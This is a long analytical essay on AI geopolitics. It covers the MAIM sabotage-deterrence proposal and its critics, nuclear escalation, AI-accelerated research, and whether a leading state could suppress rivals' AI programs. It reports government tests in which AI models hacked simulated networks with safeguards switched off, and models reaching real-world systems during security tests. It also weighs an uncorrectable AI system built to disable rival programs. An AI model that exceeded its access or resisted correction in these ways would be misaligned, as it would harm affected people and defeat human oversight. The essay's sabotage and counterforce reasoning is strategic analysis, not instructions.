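The strategy rests on a prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems to threaten their survival. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelmed every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms, and a state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whether or not they trust the people in charge. They also have the means, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centers that are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state which expects sabotage will not make an open bid for dominance, and they think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

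They arrange the possible actions on a ladder, from the least provocative to the most.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI developer's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centers or the power plants that supply them, deleting code |
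| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and much of their advice is about keeping a small incident from growing into a war. They say states should tell one another in advance what would lead them to escalate. States should also build large data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary commercial service for a dangerous project. And they should agree not to fortify their data centers, since the threat works only on a project that rivals can still sabotage. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation.

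MAIM restrains the leader at least as much as its rival. If the United States raced alone toward superintelligence, China would sabotage American data centers, and the United States would respond the same way to a Chinese attempt. Both would keep their AI programs, and neither would dominate the other. To suppress its rival permanently, a leader would need to be able to sabotage the rival's data centers while keeping its own safe.

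### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects that a state can't respond to a dangerous project it hasn't noticed. Spies and satellites mostly track chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. Progress may also come too fast for a government to react, or emerge from any of a dozen or more companies. Spying to monitor a rival also looks very much like spying to steal its methods, so the monitoring could itself raise tensions.

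Arnold worries that the United States could either overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that a breakthrough was near, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model. Each side would also know that the other was guessing, and might strike first for fear of being attacked by mistake.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, agrees that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but says that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair point, because two frightened governments would be worse off without agreed procedures than with them. Still, MAIM requires governments to be ready to attack based on what they see. A government with no such plans might misread a rival's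 stockpile of chips and do nothing worse than spend more on its own chips.

### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, meaning an act that will bring a response, because everyone can tell whether a missile has been launched. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no comparable line. A leading AI power could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war.

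Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI with no human researchers involved. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts say months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

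That example shows that a vague threat can deter an act that is easy to recognize. Everyone would notice if the grid went down. A recursion may be much harder to recognize, because AI is taking over research gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a recursion's early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. A rival would have to decide at what point the remaining human researchers no longer mattered, and then find out whether a company with strong reasons to hide it had reached that point.

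### Whether the threat would change a rival's mind

Sabotage may not work well enough for the threat of it to deter rivals. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centers, move a training run elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Earlier evidence supports them. Stuxnet probably set Iran's nuclear program back by months, and the model of attacks on compute gave delays of one to five years.

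Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hiding from sabotage is expensive, because burying a leading data center deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That sum is less forbidding now than it was in early 2025, since Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in a year and the UAE is considering underground sites. The delay is probably the stronger deterrent to building underground, since a state in a race can't easily spare the extra years.

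Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, raised a more basic problem. A threat normally works because defying it would leave the target worse off than obeying. But a state that defies a threat to sabotage its AI project loses, at worst, the project it would have given up by obeying, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They concede a lot here, because a threat that only slows a rival's project does not prevent it. They could have answered RAND more directly by pointing out that MAIM would require a state to give up only the AI projects its rivals find most dangerous. A state that complied could keep the data centers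 that serve its businesses and hospitals, which it might lose if it refused. If the leader instead demanded a permanent ceiling on everything the target builds, the bargain would be much worse for the target, which would have little left to protect by complying.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Drawing partly on the RAND study, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them.

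| What made nuclear deterrence work | The equivalent for AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A clear act to respond to | No clear threshold |
| Visible attacks | Secret or misleading projects |
| Known attackers | Attacks that are easy to disguise |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation that is almost sure to succeed | Uncertain, since a target may recover |
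| Weapons that do nothing by themselves | AI that may escape its owner's control |
| Rules that both sides understand | No shared understanding yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. MAD relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM would disable a project before it could do harm. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker. A developer that fears sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

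Iran is a better comparison than the Cold War, but not an encouraging one. The threat of attack failed to stop Iran from enriching uranium to near weapons grade, and the United States and Israel have had to carry it out twice. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM can hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states have a more reliable arrangement.

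### The odds of a standoff

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who co-wrote the earlier critique, later reduced the argument to three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and put rough odds on each. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. The first claim is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that, if China expects this, it acts on that fear and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, if China does so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%). Together, these odds give about a one in four chance that all three claims hold (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

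These are one researcher's guesses, but their structure shows where the threat could fail. China might doubt that today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence, as many influential people there do. It might expect to catch up quickly by stealing or copying American models, and so see no need to attack. It might fear American retaliation. Or the United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

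Even in the successful quarter of cases, the gain is modest, since Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. He leaves open whether the standoff would then last for years or end when one side secretly broke out. He thinks that depends above all on whether each side can verify that the other is complying, because otherwise both will be tempted to cheat first.

### The CNAS study and its headlines

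On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study considers how competition between the United States and China might change if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, were close or already here. One of its nine recommendations is to run a scenario exercise on when and how the American government might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Others include talks with China about AI, a technical system for tracking progress toward AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

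The press made this sound much more like a plan for war. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider", but the OECD entry recast the study as a proposal for strikes. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that instruction to Stokes.

The headlines are right that Stokes discusses bombing data centers, including before China has AGI. But the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes him as calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He also doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant, which weakens the case for attacking anyone over it. An exercise could well lead officials to conclude that they should never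 strike.

华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on a Chinese-language news site with a large Canadian section, gave readers a harsher version. Its headline begins with the words "utterly reckless", and it describes Stokes as threatening preventive strikes. It concedes that a think tank does not make government policy, but says that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Such coverage matters because deterrence depends on how the other side understands the threat. If Chinese officials relied on headlines like this one, they would see a threat that no American government had made, with no indication of what China could do to avoid an attack. They might respond by hiding their data centers, which would make every part of MAIM harder to carry out.

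### Promises a leader cannot keep

A leading state could promise a frightened rival that it won't use superintelligence against it, but the leader would eventually become too strong for anyone to enforce that promise. The political scientist James Fearon described such commitment problems in a 1995 article on why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would. A declining state may accept a damaging war now because no deal will bind its opponent once that opponent is much stronger.

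Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even a sincere president could not bind the next one. The leading state's usual reasons to keep its word, such as fear of sanctions or of losing allies, would also matter less once it no longer needed anyone's help.

Delaney suggests writing the promise into the AI. The United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to verify that the models it had examined were the ones the American military was using. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI could make binding commitments easier in general. Even if so, the rival would need the commitment before such AI existed.

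*Against racing to AGI* treats preventive war as especially likely when a leader can't make a believable promise of this kind. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman developed the point in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the belief that superintelligence brings decisive military power makes a race attractive, but also gives every rival a reason to attack the likely winner. They add that a race makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI and endangers liberal democracy in the winning country.

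The threat of sabotage can change whether a state should race. *Against racing to AGI* lays out the usual argument for racing, in which a state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. But suppose a state racing alone may suffer an attack that leaves it with 0 points. If the chance of that is above 25%, racing alone is worth less than 3 points on average, so a state does best to hold back if its rival does too. If its rival races, it should still race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because restraint is in both states' interest only if each is confident that the other will hold back.

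### Escalation between nuclear powers

A nuclear-armed state is likely to answer a threat to sabotage its AI with a threat of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja treat warnings of this kind as proof that vague red lines deter. If they are right, such warnings would also deter China from sabotaging American AI projects, as MAIM requires. A missile attack on an American data center would be even riskier for China than a cyberattack.

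Suppose a threatened state has a chance *p* of being dominated if it does nothing. Sabotage has a chance *q* of preventing that, but also a chance *w* of starting a nuclear war. If domination and nuclear war are equally bad, the state should choose the option more likely to avoid both. Doing nothing avoids both with probability 1 − *p*, and sabotage does so with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *p* + *pq*). Sabotage is therefore the better bet when *w* is below *pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*).

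| Chance of domination if the state does nothing | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if sabotage works half the time | The same if sabotage works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% |

This pattern is plausible, although no government calculates so precisely, and one that considered nuclear war worse than domination would accept less risk. A threat of drastic action is hard to believe while the danger still seems remote, but a state might take appalling risks to stop a rival whose victory seems nearly certain. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

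A third country could also drag the two AI powers into a conflict. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no prospect of winning the race itself. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage would slow American AI whoever did it, but the American government would also want to punish somebody. If a Russian operation ruined an American training run and left traces that pointed to Beijing, the United States might punish China by mistake.

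A state whose AI project was sabotaged could retaliate against civilian infrastructure instead of data centers. In February 2024 American security agencies and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought this access had little value for ordinary spying and concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis. China denies involvement. If the agencies are right, China could respond to an attack on its AI program by cutting off electricity or water in American cities.

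American politicians have begun to rehearse for such attacks. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees faced a simulated Chinese cyber campaign set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded Chinese operations played the Chinese side.

Hidden access of this kind can make both sides more cautious, because each knows that the other could hurt its civilians, but it can also push them toward war. Defenders may find and remove the access at any time, so the state that holds it has reason to use it early in a crisis. A government that finds foreign hackers in its water system can't easily tell whether they are preparing to retaliate or to attack first.

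### Whether anyone would fight over software

Many people find it hard to believe that a state would go to war over a computer program, since training an AI model is legal and ordinary and bombing another country's companies is not. *The Path of Most Resistance* groups AGI with information technologies, whose harms are intangible and whose uses are mostly civilian, and argues that leaders feel less urgency about controlling such technologies than about weapons with visible effects. If leaders are reluctant even to regulate AGI, they are unlikely to start a war over it. This view also has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, which was openly aimed at a bomb. The United States never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

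*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of current and former American decision-makers, found that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. But respondents ranked an adversary's misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, as the top threat. Defenses are at least as appropriate a response to that threat as attacks on data centers. In China, according to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but does not guide the AI industry as it does in Silicon Valley.

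Attitudes could change quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A few demonstrations of AI that could disable a country's defenses would probably do more to change minds than strategy papers. Iran has already attacked commercial data centers, though during a war that started for other reasons.

States also have many options short of war. They already spy on one another's AI companies, and a government could corrupt a rival's training run without much fear of a military response. Such threats are credible, but carrying them out would probably delay the rival by only months. Destroying data centers and chip plants might delay it by years, but a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to doubt that anyone would attack them.

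### Making a threat last

A successful threat takes fewer resources to maintain than a campaign of attacks. Nuclear deterrence has lasted more than seventy years, but it only requires states not to use their weapons. A leading AI power would have to stop its rivals from building AI at all, and nuclear deterrence did not stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons.

To hold back a rival's AI program for decades, the leader would have to remain able to damage it. MAIM depends on both sides leaving their data centers exposed, and each has reason to protect its own. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite: the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. If China did the same, American threats of sabotage would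 deter it much less. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model, lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defenses.

The threat would weaken further as projects became smaller and better hidden. As the compute needed for a forbidden model fell, states would be more tempted to cheat and less likely to be caught. Each new government on either side would also have to believe that the other side still meant what its earlier governments had said.

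The leader would also have to avoid attacking by mistake. Suppose false alarms lead to an attack in 2% of years, and one such attack in ten ends in nuclear war. Over fifty years the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 64% (1 − 0.98^50), and the chance of nuclear war is about 10% (1 − 0.998^50). The leader could demand better evidence before acting, but would then miss more real projects.

Inspections would reduce both kinds of error, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to develop into a system of verification. They write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". A rival would be unlikely to admit inspectors for fifty years without getting something in return, most likely the right to inspect the leader's data centers and a limit on the leader's own AI. A leader that accepted those terms might well restrain its rival for a long time, but it would have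 to give up its own bid for dominance.

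## A leader whose own AI is far stronger

The leaders in the earlier cases had better bombs, spies or chips than their rivals, but none had AI that outperformed the best human scientists, hackers and intelligence analysts. A leader with such AI might find hidden sites that no human analyst could and break into networks faster than defenders could repair them. If its lead also kept growing, a rival's chance of breaking through each year might fall fast enough for suppression to last.

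A leader's AI might help it stay ahead by speeding up AI research, giving it control of rivals' computers, making their nuclear weapons ineffective, or growing its economy so large that rivals hardly mattered. In each case, the leader would need time to use its advantage before rivals attacked, caught up or stole the technology.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice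 as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks the multiple needed today may be about ten, because researchers find the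 easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

The same formula suggests how much a chip shortage would slow a rival. Suppose both sides have equally good researchers, but the leader has seven times as much compute for experiments, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese compute since 2022. The rival would discover improvements at 38% of the leader's speed (1/√7). If AI did all the research, the amount of labor would also depend on chips, and the rival would fall to a seventh of the leader's speed. Automation could therefore make a compute advantage much more valuable than it is now, at least against a rival that cannot copy the results.

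METR's assessment does not measure any of this, because it compares one American company with its own past and includes no data from inside a Chinese developer. When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a rival could use as soon as it leaked.

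A rival that follows the same path some months later will speed up too. If it stays six months behind while both accelerate to eight times the old pace, the leader's advantage grows from six months' to four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the rival might be unable to defend itself against the leader's AI. But the gap shrinks again when progress slows, as it eventually must if good ideas run out or chips become the limit. A leader relying on faster research would have to turn its temporary advantage into a more lasting one before then.

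Chinese developers have followed quickly so far. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Such comparisons may understate the American lead, because companies have stronger models they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are included. A rival that judges the leader by its public models could therefore learn too late how far behind it is.

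### Breaking into every network

A leader with much better hacking tools could try to sabotage every rival developer at once. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) is good evidence that AI can already do some of the necessary work. The institute, which is the British government's AI testing body, spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

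GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time.

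According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A government using its own model would switch off the safeguards too, so their absence matters little here. The lack of defenders matters more, because sabotaging AI training would require staying for months inside a data center whose staff are looking for the intruder. A model that can break into an unwatched network in fifteen hours may not be able to do that. Cost would hardly limit such a campaign, since a thousand runs at the median price would come to $168,000.

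The institute's results also show that a lead in hacking may be brief. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. If a rival made the same progress a few months later, it could soon attack the leader's own data centers. Weaker attackers are already benefiting from AI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Cheap and capable open models helped the attackers, though they used no new weaknesses.

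AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that the developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But a leader's companies and its rival's companies run much of the same software. If the leader publishes a repair, it protects the rival too, and if it keeps the flaw secret for use in an attack, its own systems stay exposed to anyone else whose AI finds it.

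Attackers may still keep an advantage for some time. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that AI is better suited to attack because software can easily check whether an attack worked, while defense has no equally clear test. A bad repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each one. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon does not think AI-run defense is reliable enough yet. But his argument is mainly about ordinary organizations. A government that believed a foreign power was sabotaging its AI program might tolerate a few outages to keep the intruders out.

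In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. But China is already aware of the danger, so a leader that attacked it with such tools would probably surprise it less.

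### Neutralizing nuclear retaliation

A leader that controlled its rival's civilian networks would still face the rival's nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways AI might remove that obstacle. The leader could destroy the weapons before the rival fired them, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

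Submarines would be the hardest weapons to find because they can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar does not work through seawater, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors, underwater drones and satellites to pick out faint traces that people would miss. The rival could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so the leader would have to find every submarine at the same moment.

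Mobile missile launchers are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China shows its launchers in parades, so there are pictures for training AI to recognize them. AI could greatly reduce the area to be searched. But launchers can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, and travel among decoys. Many of these defenses are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

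Finding most of the weapons would not be enough. If the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each of six submarines and a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be 27% (0.95^6 × 0.99^100). To have a 95% chance of destroying all the launchers, even without the submarines, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each one. Real attempts would not be independent, since one undetected trick could hide many launchers from the same software.

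Missile defense could stop some of the surviving warheads. If one submarine fired 200 and the leader intercepted 95%, ten would still get through. The leader's work on its defenses would also be hard to hide, so the rival could add decoys and warheads while they were being built.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on the command network the most plausible way to stop retaliation. A bunker 700 meters underground may be safe from missiles, but the commanders inside still have to send orders to the forces outside. The Zero Energy result makes such an attack somewhat easier to imagine, although a simulated company network is a poor substitute for a nuclear command system. A government that feared losing contact with its forces might let submarine commanders fire without further orders, which would defeat the attack but make an accidental war more likely.

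A leader could not test any of this on the real target, and would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's prediction that retaliation would be impossible. Even a strike described as 95% effective would be extremely dangerous. That figure could mean destroying 95% of 600 warheads, which would leave 30, or having a 95% chance of destroying them all, which would leave a one in twenty chance of losing many of the leader's own cities.

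Very fast AI progress could give the leader a brief opening. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt their forces. The rival might find it very hard to detect better analysis of existing satellite data, unlike a huge new network of sensors or interceptors. But to threaten the rival into shutting down its AI program, the leader would have to reveal that it could find the rival's weapons, and the rival would then begin moving and hiding them differently.

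### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might become much richer than the rest of the world combined without going to war. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has examined whether one country could outgrow the others this way once AI and robots do most of the work. More output would pay for more chips, factories and robots, which would produce more output. The leader could then afford defenses and weapons that no rival could match.

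How long this takes depends on how quickly other countries adopt the technology. The table assumes that the leader starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share.

| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Time until the leader has 90% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 5 years |
| 30% | 3% | 14 years |
| 30% | 20% | 41 years |
| 30% | 30% | Never |

A leader starting with a sixth of world output, closer to China's share, would need one to six more years. No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for a decade, let alone doubled every year, so even the slower cases assume that AI transforms physical industry. Selling AI services abroad would make the leader richer but also raise growth elsewhere, so its share of world output would take longer to rise.

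If growth keeps accelerating, the leader can pull away even from a rival that copies everything a year later. Suppose the leader's output doubles in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and three months. A rival exactly one year behind has 84% of the leader's output after the first doubling, half after the third and 21% after the fifth. The rival would close much of the gap once shortages of energy, minerals or land slowed the leader down.

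Rivals would have years of warning, because a country cannot hide thousands of new factories and power plants. They could withhold raw materials, buy or steal the technology, or attack while they still had the chance. Great wealth alone would not let the leader dictate to a nuclear power. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power to coerce Russia on matters Russia considers vital. A rival with 10% of a vastly larger world economy might also still afford a very capable AI program.

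Faster research could improve a leader's hacking tools, and a larger economy could pay for sensors, interceptors and chips. Together, these advantages might last even if none would alone. But they all depend partly on the leader's best AI, which a rival could steal.

### Stealing the lead

Stealing the leader's model weights could give a rival in one day what the leader had spent years developing. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that American spending on AI would be wasted if China could steal the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* judged in 2025 that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The leader could use its AI to strengthen its security, but a rival a few months behind would have its own AI capable of breaking into hardened networks.

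Aschenbrenner's claim goes too far in one respect, because a rival with stolen weights but few chips could run only a few copies of the model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, roughly estimates that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users have. If the rival had a seventh of the leader's chips, it could run at most a seventh as many AI researchers, and the leader would start pulling ahead again. But a rival that stole the leader's best model once a year would never be more than a year behind in model quality for long.

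To keep a growing lead, the leader must also prevent every important theft of its model's weights while its own researchers, engineers and government agencies go on using the model. It could give fewer people access to the weights, but that would slow the research meant to extend its lead.

### American and Chinese leaders

An American leader would find suppression easier than a Chinese one would, mainly because the United States and its partners control so much of the world's compute.

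| | American leader | Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Can withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines with its partners' help | Has no comparable hold on advanced chips |
| Materials and industry | Needs Chinese magnets and other materials to build robots and weapons | Can withhold those materials and build many machines at home |
| Military reach | Has allies and bases near China | Can hit Taiwan's chip plants but has few conventional means of hitting the American mainland |
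| What the rival would still have | Many researchers, cheap energy and a growing chip industry | Far more compute, large AI companies and wealthy allies |
| Risk of nuclear retaliation | High | High |

The comparison depends on how China came to lead. If it had built a chip industry as large as the American one, the chip controls would already have failed, and China would have machines and materials that it could refuse to sell. If China had instead found a much better algorithm, it would have to stop the United States from learning that algorithm and using it on several times as many chips. China could lose its lead within months if the algorithm leaked.

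China would be better placed than the United States to turn a lead in AI into a lead in physical production, because it would need fewer foreign parts to build large numbers of robots or drones. That would help China outgrow the United States, but it would take years, and American companies could be catching up during that time.

### Reassuring rivals

A leader might not need to suppress its rivals as much if they did not expect it to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use superior AI to threaten their survival. A rival that believed this might accept second place instead of attacking American data centers or hiding its own AI program.

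Many ordinary signals of goodwill would not convince a weaker rival. Suppose the United States spent a large sum to demonstrate peaceful intentions. An aggressive leader would spend just as much and break its promise later, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack by the rival. It would go on to dominate everyone.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements that would harm the leader only if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked the rival. Patell and Guest also consider weapons built to fire only in response to aggression. They say such measures are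 far outside current policy and would need major technical work.

Modest promises could be enough to prevent an attack, even without complete reassurance, if a rival doubts that AI could give anyone decisive power or that the United States would use it for conquest. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. But a leader that wants to suppress its rivals permanently has to take away their hope of catching up, which makes them harder to reassure.

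A leader could instead promise to leave its rivals' governments, territory and ordinary businesses alone and block only their most advanced AI. This would be better for rivals than general domination, but they would have to trust the leader for as long as the ban lasted, with no comparable AI of their own to fall back on. Each strike or act of sabotage to enforce the ban would also make the promise harder to believe.

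### The leader's own will and control

A leader able to suppress its rivals would also have to keep wanting to. Mateusz gives the extreme example of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose small population has stone-age tools and has driven off every attempt at contact. Modern states could overpower the islanders but have not, partly for moral reasons. The example shows that an enormous technological gap need not lead to control, though it is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do to a dangerous rival.

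American law would only weakly limit a campaign to suppress a rival's AI program. Patell and Guest describe how presidents have ordered limited attacks without asking Congress, as the Trump administration did against Iran in 2025. A president can also delay telling most members of the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations, possibly for years. These gaps would help a determined president begin sabotaging a rival's program, but the next president would not have to continue. China has no national elections that could end such a campaign, but a new leader could have different aims, and decades of expense and danger might wear down any government.

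The leader could use an AI system to detect rival programs and disable them. Such a system would not retire or lose an election, so this is perhaps the most plausible way for suppression to outlast the people who started it. But AI developers keep replacing their systems with better ones, so each system would have to pass its instructions on to its successor unchanged. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. They also warn that the ability to fix an AI's behavior forever could lock in bad instructions as easily as good ones. If the leader kept the power to change the system, a later government could switch it off, but without that power nobody could correct its errors, such as mistaking a hospital's computers for a forbidden project.

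Current AI is not reliable enough to suppress rival states' AI programs. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A system built for suppression would be much better at hacking and would run without the usual safeguards. AI agents acting without oversight also rank very high among Beijing's concerns, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

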